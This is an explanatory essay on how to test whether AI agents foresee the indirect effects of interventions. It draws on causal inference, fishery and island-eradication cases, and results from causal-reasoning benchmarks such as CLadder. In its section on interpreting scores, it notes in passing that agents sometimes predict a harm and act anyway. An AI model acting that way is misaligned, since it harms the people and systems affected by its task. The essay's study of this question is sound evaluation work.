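# Testing whether AI agents anticipate the indirect consequences of their interventions

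## Interventions, indirect effects and what a test of foresight measures

Many actions do most of their good or harm indirectly, through other people's reactions, other species, or consequences that take years to appear. AI agents can now take such actions. These agents are programs that use large language models to choose what to do and then do it, and researchers have begun to test whether they foresee the indirect effects. Foresight here means predicting a consequence before acting, rather than handling it well once it appears. Most of the vocabulary for these tests comes from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, and a fishery illustrates it well.

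### A cod quota in the Baltic Sea

Cod, herring and sprat account for about 95% of the Baltic catch. *Model uncertainty and simulated multispecies fisheries management advice in the Baltic Sea* describes how herring and sprat compete for food and cod eat both. Hutniczak (2014), in *Increasing Pressure on Unregulated Species Due to Changes in Individual Vessel Quotas*, studied what Polish trawlers did as their cod quotas shrank. Crews used their boats' spare capacity to catch more pelagic (open-water) fish, which in the Baltic are mainly herring and sprat. The smaller quotas, which were meant to protect cod, therefore increased fishing pressure on the species cod eat.

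The Baltic fishery is a coupled system, meaning that a change to one part affects others. Cutting the cod quota is an intervention because somebody sets a variable from outside instead of just observing its value. Suppose managers cut the quota to increase the cod stock. Boats catch fewer cod, so more stay in the water. In a model whose variables are the quota, the sprat catch, the sprat stock and the cod stock, that gain is the direct effect of the cut on the cod stock, the part that passes through no other variable in the model. But the boats also catch more sprat, which leaves the cod less to eat. The resulting loss of cod is the indirect effect, the part that passes through at least one other variable. The total effect combines the two. If the cut saved 10,000 tonnes of cod directly and hunger then reduced the stock by 4,000 (invented figures), the total effect would be a gain of 6,000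 tonnes.

The split depends on which variables the model contains. Add the cod catch as a variable and even the first gain becomes indirect, since it now runs through the catch. Nor do the two parts always add up. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that make this precise. Write x₀ for the old setting of the intervention, x for the new one, and Z(x) for the value that the variable in between takes under x. The effects on an outcome Y, averaged over the population, are then:

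- total effect: E[Y(x, Z(x))] − E[Y(x₀, Z(x₀))]
- direct effect: E[Y(x, Z(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, Z(x₀))]
- indirect effect: E[Y(x₀, Z(x))] − E[Y(x₀, Z(x₀))]

In linear models the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect, but in other models they may not. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only alongside aspirin. If the patient gets the drug but aspirin is held at its untreated level, zero, nothing happens, so the direct effect is zero. If the patient gets aspirin without the drug, the indirect effect is also zero, assuming aspirin alone does nothing. Yet the treated patient takes both and recovers, so adding the two separately estimated effects would wrongly predict no benefit.

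Delays make the prediction even harder. The cod in the sea are a stock, a quantity that accumulates, and the births that add to it and the catches that reduce it are flows. A quota changes the catch at once, but the stock changes over years, and the loss through hunger comes later still because the sprat have to thin out first. There may also be feedback, a loop in which the effects of a change strengthen or weaken it. If hunger kept the cod stock low, managers might cut the quota again, more boats would turn to sprat, and the cod would get hungrier.

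Policy researchers often use "second-order effects" to mean indirect effects that come from the system's response to the first change. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the example of political instability in response to mass unemployment, and notes that harm to a third party need not be second-order, since it can follow immediately from the action. A spillover is an effect on people or things that the intervention was not applied to. Some statisticians call this an "indirect effect". *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) defines it as the effect on one individual of changing how others in the same group are treated. These two meanings of "indirect effect" are distinct, although they overlap in the Baltic.

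Spillovers are hard to measure because nobody can observe the same fishery both with and without a new rule. In *Spillovers in Regional Fisheries Management*, Cunningham, Bennear and Smith (2014) instead compared New England fishers with Mid-Atlantic fishers who had never landed the New England species. A New England programme that took effect in May 2010 gave groups of boats shared quotas for cod and other bottom-dwelling fish, and some members let others fish their share, which left their own boats idle. If both groups' catches would have moved in parallel without the programme, any extra change among the New Englanders is the treatment effect, the difference an intervention makes compared with no intervention. By this measure, the idled members landed 1,296 pounds more of Mid-Atlantic species per four-month period. The result passed a check in which Cunningham and colleagues pretended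 the programme had begun in 2008 and found no effect, as they should have. Several of their other estimates failed the same check or were too noisy to rely on.

Catch limits apply to the whole Mid-Atlantic fishery, so where a limit binds, the fish that newcomers catch reduce what local boats can catch. The programme then harms the comparison group, and the gap between the groups overstates what the newcomers gained. Kroetz, Reimer and colleagues (2019), in *Defining the economic scope for ecosystem-based fishery management*, warn of this kind of bias wherever evaluators use neighbouring fisheries as controls. Across 104 Alaskan fisheries between 1991 and 2015, they found that spillovers coincided with some of the six main quota-share programmes but not others. Knowing that spillovers happen is therefore not enough to predict whether the next programme will cause one.

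### Seeing a value and setting it

The Baltic food link is similarly uncertain. *Hypoxic areas, density-dependence and food limitation drive the body condition* reports a strong positive correlation between the body condition of cod and the amount of sprat from 1994 to 2014. Lindmark, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *Weak effects of local prey density and spatial overlap on predation intensity*, analysed 33,243 cod stomachs collected over three decades. Herring and sprat make up more than 75% of the diet of mid-sized cod, but cod stomachs did not contain more of either fish in places where it was more abundant. The link may be weaker than biologists thought, though both prey move so much that surveys could miss it. Even if sprat abundance and cod condition were firmly correlated, managers could not infer from that alone what would happen if they protected sprat.

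P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases in which X equaled x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody sets X to x. The two differ when a confounder, a third variable, influences both X and Y. In an imaginary set of 200 fishing years, half begin with a weak cod stock and half with a healthy one. Managers mostly cut the quota when the stock is weak. The outcome, Y, is whether the stock is above its safe limit a year later.

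| | Quota cut | Quota not cut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stock at the start | 24 of 80 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | +20 points |
| Healthy stock at the start | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | +20 points |
| All years, as observed | 40 of 100 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | −10 points |
| All years, if managers set the quota regardless of the stock | 55% | 35% | +20 points |

The cut helps in weak years and in healthy years. In the pooled record it looks harmful, because most of the cuts fall in years that were going to end badly anyway. The last row comes from a formula that Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, uses as an illustration:

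P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Here Z is the state of the stock. Weak and healthy years each get a weight of one half, so a cut gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. The observed figure weights the same two numbers by how often each kind of year occurs among the cuts: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%. The formula is right only if Z is the sole confounder, and as Pearl points out, such data cannot confirm that. The reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Pearl (2013) writes in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that educators now use it to show why causal considerations are necessary and statistical ones are not enough. An AI agent that had learned only correlations would advise against the cut.

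Pearl's 2018 paper sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Association, written P(Y | X = x), covers questions such as what a low quota tells us about the stock. Intervention, written P(Y | do(X = x)), covers questions such as what would happen to the stock if we cut the quota. Counterfactuals concern cases whose outcome is known, such as whether a stock that collapsed under an unchanged quota would have survived a cut. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to know what doubling a price would do. Its sales records cannot answer this, because earlier price rises happened under other conditions and customers may react differently this time. Pearl concluded in 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could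 answer questions about interventions it had not met before. That conclusion is less clear for language models, because their training text includes interventional information in the form of reports of experiments and explanations of mechanisms. Tests are needed to show whether a model can apply that information to a new case.

### Four abilities that tests confuse

In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate actions so often bring results that nobody expected. Shu (2026), in *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions*, summarises Merton's answer as ignorance, error, immediate interest and self-defeating prediction. Ignorance and error are failures to predict, whereas immediate interest may make a person want the near result so badly that they never weigh the later ones, including those they could have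 foreseen. A prediction defeats itself when people hear it and change course. Merton was writing about people, but the same mix of causes arises when testing an AI agent.

Knowing that an effect exists is the least demanding ability. An agent has it if it can mention that boats idled by a cod quota may start fishing for sprat. But an agent can also cover the real effects by listing every possible one. Shu built a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) from 96 public-policy cases and compared several rule-based methods for spotting side effects. In one audit, the method with the fullest coverage flagged all seven kinds of side effect in every case, so it missed none of the important ones, but only 42% of its flags were right.

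Predicting the direction and size of an effect in a new case is much harder. In an old example that Pearl retells, doctors suspected that a birth-control pill caused blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which causes clots too. Someone who fully understands both mechanisms still cannot say whether the pill raises or lowers the number of clots, because that depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant. The Alaskan programmes pose the same problem.

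An agent can also discover an effect by experiment, for instance by cutting the fishing quota in one area and watching where the boats go. This takes skill in choosing trials and interpreting their results, but an agent can do it well without prior knowledge of fish. Experiments cannot replace foresight when a trial takes years or does irreversible damage.

The remaining ability is using the prediction to change the decision. Fishery managers in Alaska have at times done this. When they introduced quota shares in one fishery, they capped what the same boats could take in another, to keep the boats from moving into it. The Mid-Atlantic managers knew that the New England programme was coming and chose not to set such caps. In Shu's results, the method that was best at finding side effects caught 97.5% of them, against 78.5% for a method based on causal loops, but it picked exactly the right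 action in 87.5% of cases, against 94.8% for the causal-loop method. A ranking on one ability therefore need not carry over to another. None of these methods is an AI agent, and Shu coded both the side effects and the right actions rather than taking them from observed outcomes, so the figures are weak evidence of how well anyone predicts the effects of real policies.

A final score is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose an agent runs a simulated fishery for twenty years and ends with plenty of cod and sprat. It may have foreseen that the boats would shift. It may also have noticed the sprat falling in year three and reversed the cut in time, followed a cautious habit that happened to suit this fishery, or been lucky. Quick reactions are enough when effects show early and the agent can reverse them, so an agent with no foresight can score well on a test with short delays. A poor score is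 ambiguous too. The agent may have predicted the loss of the sprat but given it no weight because its instructions mentioned only cod; agents do sometimes predict a harm and act anyway. Or the outcome may have been impossible to predict, since some systems limit foresight in principle.

### What an ideal test would need

An ideal test would start with known outcomes both with and without the action. This is easy in a simulation, because the researcher can run the same world twice, with the same starting point and random events, and change only the action. Outside simulations, a randomised experiment gives the average difference between treated and untreated groups, provided that treating one group does not affect the other. Comparisons like the one in New England are the third-best option, and they rely on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

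The agent must also be unable to recall the answer. If a model's training data contains the test answers, a problem called contamination, recall can be mistaken for prediction. A question about Polish trawlers and Baltic cod would be a poor test because Hutniczak published the answer in 2014. Researchers can avoid contamination by using invented species, altered rules or unpublished results.

The agent should then record a prediction of the indirect effect's direction and size before it acts. Without this record, the researcher cannot tell foresight from quick reaction, or an agent that missed the harm from one that foresaw it and went ahead. An explanation the agent gives afterwards is weak evidence, because by then the agent has seen what happened.

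Finally, the test needs a baseline that ignores indirect effects. In the invented quota example, a forecaster who considers only the direct effect predicts a gain of 10,000 tonnes when the actual gain is 6,000. An agent that predicts 7,000 has cut the error from 4,000 tonnes to 1,000, and must have taken account of something beyond the direct effect. If hunger had reduced the cod gain by only 100 tonnes, the simple forecaster would have been nearly right, and the test could not have distinguished the two. Cases are most informative when the indirect effect is large enough to reverse the sign of the total. Simpler baselines, such as always choosing the same action, matter too. In an earlier version of Shu's benchmark, a method that always recommended a pilot scheme would have been correct 77.8% of the time. Shu then balanced the cases across four possible actions, which reduced that method's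 score to 25%.

These requirements are hard to meet all at once. A simulation shows exactly what would have happened without the intervention, but an agent that predicts it well has shown only that it can predict the rules its designer wrote. A real experiment avoids this problem, but it usually yields an average over groups, often with wide error margins, and its published results can end up in the next model's training data.

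## How far indirect effects can be predicted in principle

Ecologists have a formula for the total effect of a lasting change on every species in a community, including indirect effects. But field workers can rarely measure its inputs well, and a modest error in one of them can turn a predicted gain into a predicted loss. This limits how much accuracy a test can fairly require of any forecaster.

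### Press perturbations and the community matrix

A press perturbation is a change that somebody keeps up, such as removing some of a species every year. The populations eventually settle at new levels, and the forecaster has to work out what those levels are. Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013), in *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, derive the answer from growth rates. Let X_i be the abundance of species i and f_i its growth rate, which depends on the abundance of every species and on the strength of the push, Y. At equilibrium every f_i is zero. A small push changes some growth rates directly, and the abundances then shift until all the growth rates are back at zero. The shift ΔX must satisfy J ΔX + K ΔY = 0, which gives:

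ΔX = −J⁻¹ K ΔY

K lists the push's direct effect on each species' growth rate. J is the community matrix, and its entry in row i and column j is the change in the growth rate of species i when species j becomes slightly more abundant. Novak, Yeakel and colleagues (2016) explain in *Characterizing species interactions to understand press perturbations* that ecologists use the name "community matrix" for several related matrices. Here it means the Jacobian.

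Each entry of J covers a single direct interaction, but the inverse combines them all. To see why, choose units in which each species limits its own growth at a rate of 1, and write J = B − I, where B holds the interactions between species and I is the identity matrix. Then:

−J⁻¹ = (I − B)⁻¹ = I + B + B² + B³ + …

B contains the one-step effects. Each entry of B² adds up the products of the effects along every two-step route from one species to another. B³ does the same for three-step routes, and so on, including routes that loop. The series converges only if long chains have weak effects, but the inverse gives the right total even when the series diverges.

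On an invented island, cats eat birds and rats, and rats eat birds. One extra unit of cats lowers the growth rate of birds by c = 0.4 and that of rats by k = 0.8, and one extra unit of rats lowers the growth rate of birds by m. Managers control the cats, so the matrix needs to cover only rats and birds, in that order. With semicolons between rows, J = [−1, 0; −m, −1] and −J⁻¹ = [1, 0; −m, 1]. Removing one unit of cats raises the growth rate of rats by k and that of birds by c. Multiplying −J⁻¹ by these increases gives a change of +k in rats and c − mk in birds.

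| Strength of rats' effect on birds (m) | Change in rats | Direct effect on birds | Indirect effect on birds | Total effect on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.80 | +0.40 | −0.24 | +0.16 |
| 0.5 | +0.80 | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.80 | +0.40 | −0.56 | −0.16 |

The birds gain if m is below 0.5 and lose if it is above. A diagram of who eats whom would be the same for all three rows, and an observer who counted cats, rats and birds for one season could not tell which row applied. Some ecologists have argued since the 1970s that such diagrams alone reveal little about what happens when a species is disturbed, as Berlow, Cohen and Kokkoris (2004) recount.

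If the rats also benefit from eating birds, each extra unit of birds raises the rats' growth rate by g. This creates a feedback loop, and the total effect on birds becomes (c − mk)/(1 + gm). Dividing by 1 + gm is the same as multiplying by 1 − gm + (gm)² − …, where each further trip round the loop adds a term. If g is 0.5 and m is 0.3, the birds' gain shrinks from 0.16 to about 0.14. The loop does not change the sign of the effect here, but loops in larger food webs can.

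The sign of an indirect effect can also depend on when it is measured. Suppose m is 0.7, g is zero, and each population left to itself closes about 63% of the gap to its equilibrium every year. If managers remove a unit of cats and keep it off the island, the birds increase at first because the rats have not yet multiplied. The birds stay above their starting level for about two years, then drop below it permanently. Managers who ran a two-year trial would therefore conclude that the removal had helped the birds. *Unraveling the temporal dependence of ecological interaction measures* (2025) shows by calculation and simulation that the measured sign of an interaction can flip in a long enough experiment, even when the species only compete with one another.

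The formula holds only for small pushes, and wiping out a species is a large one. In the Lotka–Volterra model, a standard model, however, each species' growth per head is a linear function of the abundances. The equations in Liang (2026), *Mutual Linearity in Nonlinear Population Dynamics*, imply that the response in this model stays exactly proportional to the push as long as all the species survive, though real ecosystems may not behave this way.

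### How often the direction is undetermined

In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis asked how well the formula predicts outcomes when the strengths of the direct interactions are known only to within an order of magnitude. He found the long-term outcomes of press perturbations "highly indeterminate", both in which species would increase and in which interactions would matter most. He also warned that short-term observations are no use for estimating long-term effects. On the invented island, if an observer knows only that m lies between 0.1 and 1, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the birds gain with a probability of 70%. The observer would need a better measurement of m to make a more certain prediction.

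Even with daily measurements, the direction of an intervention's effects can remain ambiguous. In *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024) used daily counts from 110 laboratory microcosms that other researchers had run for 19 days, each with three to five species of single-celled animals. For each microcosm, they found 500 Lotka–Volterra models that fitted the counts about equally well. They then simulated a press on one species at a time in all 500 models and compared the results, three time steps later, with the same models left alone. They called a prediction unambiguous if at least 85% of the models agreed on its direction. For 91% of the simulated presses, the models gave only ambiguous predictions. The models agreed on whether two species were competitors, partners, or predator and prey in fewer than 1%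 of cases.

These numbers measure agreement between models, and nobody applied the presses to the microcosms themselves. An 80–20 split counts as ambiguous here, although a forecaster could still use it. The models also had only counts from undisturbed populations to learn from. Adding or removing a species in a few of the microcosms might have ruled out many of the 500 candidates. The study suggests that even with five species and no weather, observing a system closely can leave the effects of intervening in it uncertain.

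Others are more hopeful. *Informing management decisions for ecological networks* (2020), led by Matthew Adams, tested fitted models on thousands of simulated population records and concluded that uncertain models can still help managers decide, according to a summary by ACEMS, the Australian mathematics centre where Adams worked. Botelho and colleagues object that tests of this general kind make models look better than they are when the same equations are used to generate the data and fit them. The two positions are compatible because a model may be too uncertain to forecast every species but still good enough to rank two options.

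Aufderheide and colleagues applied their formula to Gatun Lake in Panama, where the arrival of a predatory fish, the peacock bass, had already changed the food web. They estimated most of the inputs from rough rules about body size. The model predicted the right direction of change for nine of twelve groups of species, but guessing that every group would decline would have been right for at least seven. Its two counterintuitive predictions, that black terns and a group of small fish would benefit because their competitors declined, were both wrong. It also missed the one counterintuitive change that did occur, a rise in the blackbelt cichlid. The model therefore did well on the easy predictions but failed on the indirect effects that matter for a test of foresight. The comparison was made after the fact with crude inputs, and better measurements might have corrected the errors. In simulated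 food webs, Aufderheide and colleagues found that the death and feeding rates of long-lived top predators with varied diets were the most valuable inputs to measure accurately.

### Macquarie Island

The Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island* describes a sub-Antarctic island that really did have cats, rats and birds, along with mice and rabbits. In 1978, when rabbit numbers peaked at 130,000, managers released the Myxoma virus to kill them. The population eventually fell to about 20,000 and the vegetation recovered. With fewer rabbits to eat, the cats turned to seabirds. Managers began eradicating the cats in 1985 and killed the last one in 2000. Rabbits then multiplied and severely damaged the island's plants.

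Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, attributed the rabbit boom to the removal of the cats and estimated that further conservation work would cost more than A$24 million. The case looks like a good test question because an agent would have to see that removing a predator to protect birds could let rabbits multiply and ruin the vegetation.

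Dowding, Murphy and colleagues (2009), in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, accepted that rabbits had wrecked the plants but disputed the role of the cats. The supply of the virus had failed at almost the same time as the cats were removed. The laboratory produced no new stock between early 1999 and late 2000, its last batch expired in April 2002, and staff used what remained over ever smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. Vegetation had been recovering for two decades, which gave the rabbits plenty to eat, and several autumns had been warm. Rabbits had also flourished alongside cats for a century before the virus arrived. By 2008 and 2009 their numbers were falling again, even though there were no cats and no fresh virus.

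In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited* (2009), Bergstrom and colleagues replied that cats had failed to control the early rabbits because the cats then had far more seabirds to eat. They also reran their models to include the number of rabbits that staff had shot each year with virus-soaked pellets. The absence of cats still accounted for about 20,000 or 40,000 extra rabbits, depending on which population estimates they used. The virus had an effect they described as small in one model and no statistically significant effect in the other.

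That description of the virus is open to question, because the coefficient gives the effect of each rabbit hit. In the first model, removing the cats raises the logarithm of rabbit numbers by 0.165, and each hit lowers it by 0.00034. About 490 fewer hits a year would therefore raise rabbit numbers as much as removing every cat, and the scale on the chart of annual hits runs to 1,600. The reply gives good support for some effect of the cats, but it does not show that losing the virus mattered little. Because both controls disappeared together, it may never be possible to separate their effects using the record.

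The 1996 plan for the cats mentioned that rabbits might increase and budgeted for the virus, though Bergstrom and colleagues point out that the warning took up a single sentence. Nobody foresaw that the virus would run out. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island albatrosses breed easier after rabbit eradication* reports that vegetation on the albatrosses' breeding slopes recovered rapidly after a later programme eradicated the rabbits. This confirmed the part of the account that both sides accepted, but the role of the cat eradication is still disputed. A benchmark that treated "the cat eradication caused the rabbit boom" as the correct answer would penalise an agent for a view that specialists have defended in print.

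### When people adjust to the policy

Economic forecasters face a further difficulty because people form expectations about policy and act on them. In "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976), Robert Lucas argued that this undermined the models governments were using to compare policies. Economists had estimated the models' equations from behaviour under old policies. A new policy would change people's expectations and therefore their behaviour, so the equations would no longer hold.

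Inflation and unemployment are the usual example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment equals 5% minus half the gap between actual and expected inflation. For years inflation varies unpredictably around 2%, and everybody expects 2%. In the data, each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A government that treats this as a stable trade-off might choose 4% inflation permanently, hoping to lower unemployment to 4%. Unemployment does fall to 4% for a while. Then people come to expect 4% inflation, the gap closes, and unemployment returns to 5% with inflation still at 4%.

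This can happen without a confounder. The past surprises in inflation did lower unemployment, and a randomised experiment with one-year surprises would have found the same half-point effect. The mistake is to expect the same effect from a permanent change, which people can see and plan around. So even an agent that has learned causes from good experiments can make wrong predictions if the proposed policy changes how people respond.

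Lucas's remedy was to model people's goals and constraints, which a policy is less likely to change, and then work out their best response to the new rules. For the Polish trawler crews, records from years of generous cod quotas would have been a poor guide to how much sprat they would catch when cod quotas were small. Someone who knew that the crews had spare capacity and needed to earn a living might have guessed the direction of the change, but not its size. Ecologists have a similar concern about their own statistical models. Railsback (2025) warns that models which assume the past predicts future responses are risky when a system is changing rapidly.

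### Two theorems about world models

Good forecasts may still be possible where the relevant mechanisms can be learned. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind concern what an agent must have learned if it performs well enough. Both use the idea of a world model, which here means whatever an agent uses to predict how its surroundings will respond to an action. People use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing a world model.

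Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment that interventions may alter. The agent learns which intervention has occurred before it decides, and it has to choose well without retraining. They prove that if the agent chooses optimally under every mixture of "local" interventions (ones that set or transform a variable without reference to the others), its choices determine the full causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its payoff. This holds for almost all decision problems of this kind, provided that the best choice depends on the environment. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, its choices determine an approximate causal model whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

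The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's choice changes. The agent is told that intervention A happens with probability p and intervention B otherwise, and p is raised until the agent switches from one option to another. The two options must be equally good at that point, which gives an equation linking the hidden probabilities, and enough of these equations determine the model.

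The theorem does not cover agents whose decisions change the environment their payoff depends on. It covers a doctor who sorts patients by risk, since the sorting does not alter the disease, but not an agent that sets a cod quota or removes cats, which is the kind of agent whose foresight is in question. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such agents, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up on this case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

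Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do let the agent act on its environment. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then recover an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most:

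|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 101 and δ = 10%, the estimate for an event with a 50% chance is within about 7 percentage points. For an event with a 1% chance, it is within about 1.5 points, so it could be anywhere from zero to 2.5%. An agent can therefore be very good at long tasks and still estimate the probability of rare events poorly, possibly including the collapse of a fishery. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not provide any information about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

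The assumptions are strict: the agent sees the full state of the environment, there are finitely many states, the probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. Extinction breaks the last condition, because no sequence of actions can bring a lost species back. Lucas's example breaks the condition of fixed probabilities, unless people's expectations count as part of the state and the agent can observe them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement that the agent see everything. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed some goals completely, so the conditions may be stricter than necessary.

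These theorems don't show that a capable language model must have a causal model of the fishery. In both, an agent's choices encode a model if it performs well enough across enough situations, but neither paper checks whether any language model meets that condition. Checking would require testing the language model on a wide range of interventions and goals in the system concerned, which a test of foresight would do anyway. A language model might also do well on goals that resemble its training data and badly on others. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) starts from the limits of treating language models as complete world models and uses them as partial ones instead.

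Richens and colleagues stress that, even where the conditions hold, they have proved only that the agent's choices contain the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The model also need not match the forecasts the agent writes when asked.

### Scoring forecasts when several outcomes were possible

In the invented island example, the best forecast for someone who knows only that m lies between 0.1 and 1 is a 70% chance that the birds gain. If the test designer has set m to 0.7, the birds lose. A test with one right answer would then mark this forecaster wrong and give full credit to someone who merely guessed that the birds would lose. A fairer test would draw many values of m from the stated range, record how often the birds gain, and score the forecast probability against that frequency. Where chance events also matter, it would run the simulation many times for each value.

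*Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions* combines experimental data with repeated random draws to estimate how far the direction of fish effects on plankton is undetermined.

The right probability depends on what the tester tells the agent. If the instructions give m as 0.7, the loss of birds follows by arithmetic, and a 70% forecast of a gain is a mistake. The test should also include effects whose direction is certain, so that an agent cannot do well by answering 50% to everything. On the island, the rats increase whatever the value of m, so a good forecaster who isn't told m would be sure about the rats but unsure about the birds. Real systems also have some effects like this. According to ACAP's *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project*, Raymond and colleagues found in a 2011 study of the later eradications on Macquarie that qualitative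 models gave consistent predictions in some cases despite great uncertainty about the interactions.

Outside a simulation, a tester sees only one outcome per case, so they need many cases to check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But a good forecasting record does not guarantee good decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) uses classic fishery examples to show that a manager who always picks the model with the best forecast score can end up with fewer fish or lower yields, while growing increasingly confident that the model is right. It recommends continuing to consider a broader set of models.

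## Written questions about causes, policies and their consequences

The simplest way to test whether a language model understands interventions is to ask it in writing. Some researchers ask yes-or-no questions whose answers a computer can work out from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. Others ask open questions about policies or disasters and grade the answers. The yes-or-no questions have definite correct answers, but models can often give them without working out any effects. Open questions are closer to what an agent faces before it acts, but they are hard to grade fairly.

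### Questions with a computable answer

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, one of the most widely used tests of this kind, in 2023. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each example has four parts: a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a query, a program that computes the answer from the graph and query, and a template that translates everything into English. The questions cover Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning (seeing, doing and imagining). Some questions replace the variables with made-up words, such as "zory affects gwet", so that knowledge of the world doesn't help.

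Here is an intervention question in this style, with invented numbers. Zory affects gwet and plim, and gwet affects plim. Without zory, the chance of plim is 20% without gwet and 35% with it. With zory, the chance of plim is 60% without gwet and 70% with it. Zory is present in 40% of cases. Does gwet make plim more likely?

Zory is a confounder here, so Pearl's formula averages over it:

- P(plim | do(gwet)) = 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 70% = 49%
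- P(plim | do(no gwet)) = 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 60% = 36%

The difference of 13 points is the average treatment effect, so the answer is yes. The graph determines the formula. If zory lay on the path from gwet to plim instead, averaging over it in this way would remove part of the effect. But the answer is only yes or no, and someone who ignored the graph and compared the first two numbers, 20% and 35%, would also have said yes.

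Corr2Cause, which also appeared in 2023, lists which variables are correlated, without giving the causal graph, and asks whether a causal claim follows. Suppose that A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. If there are no other variables and no effects that exactly cancel, A and B must both be causes of C, because any other causal graph linking them to C would make A and B correlate too. Early models did little better than chance on this test (Xun 2026, *Evidence-Type Competition*). Neither CLadder nor Corr2Cause asks how large an effect is.

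In 2023, GPT-4 got 62% of CLadder's questions right, when guessing would have got about half. A prompt that led it through the formal steps raised this to 70%. By 2025, much smaller models were doing better because they could reason at length before answering. In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025), Qwen3-32B, an open model of this type, got 84% of all 10,112 questions right, and 89% when it debated its answers with a version of another open model, DeepSeek-R1. In an earlier study, three trained graduate students scored 94.8% on a sample of 100 questions. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used CLadder's generator to make 9,866 new questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 94.7% of them right with a medium amount of reasoning.

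### Whether intervention questions are harder

As expected, scores fall from the lowest of Pearl's levels to the highest. Qwen3-32B correctly answered 94% of the seeing questions, 90% of the doing questions and 72% of the imagining questions. Each level includes several types of question, which Clarke and colleagues also scored separately. They compared the language models with a random forest, a simple statistical classifier. It was trained on other CLadder questions and used only surface features of the text, such as its length, certain phrases, and the first, second and last numbers.

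| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 90.4% | 63.2% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Direct effect | 81.2% | 69.5% | 80.2% | 89.6% |
| Indirect effect | 81.5% | 63.9% | 79.0% | 93.3% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 67.1% | 70.1% | 94.0% |

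Models therefore score higher on plain intervention questions than on correlation questions, by 35 points in GPT-4's case. This does not mean that they understand interventions better, because many of the treatment-effect questions can be answered by comparing the chance of the outcome without the treatment to the chance with it, both of which are given, as in the zory example. Some of these questions contain seven numbers, but the first two are still enough.

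Clarke and colleagues then deleted the graph and the background conditions, which are needed to be sure which formula applies. Five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers instead deleted the first probability, the second or all of them, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. This is partly because in some CLadder sets the effects in every everyday story run in a consistent direction, so recognising the story can be enough to answer correctly. But small changes in wording could sharply reduce performance. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when the researchers cut "hard" from "hard-working".

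They conclude that the models most likely learned such patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. This is possible, since four small open models that started near chance passed 94% after training on 16,000 public examples. The explanation may be simpler for treatment effects, because those questions can be answered by comparing two numbers, without leaked answers. The same four models already scored between 79.5% and 97.3% on them before that training, when they had probably never seen CLadder. If a model no longer has the graph, filling in a likely one from the story is what a person would do and isn't a sign of poor reasoning.

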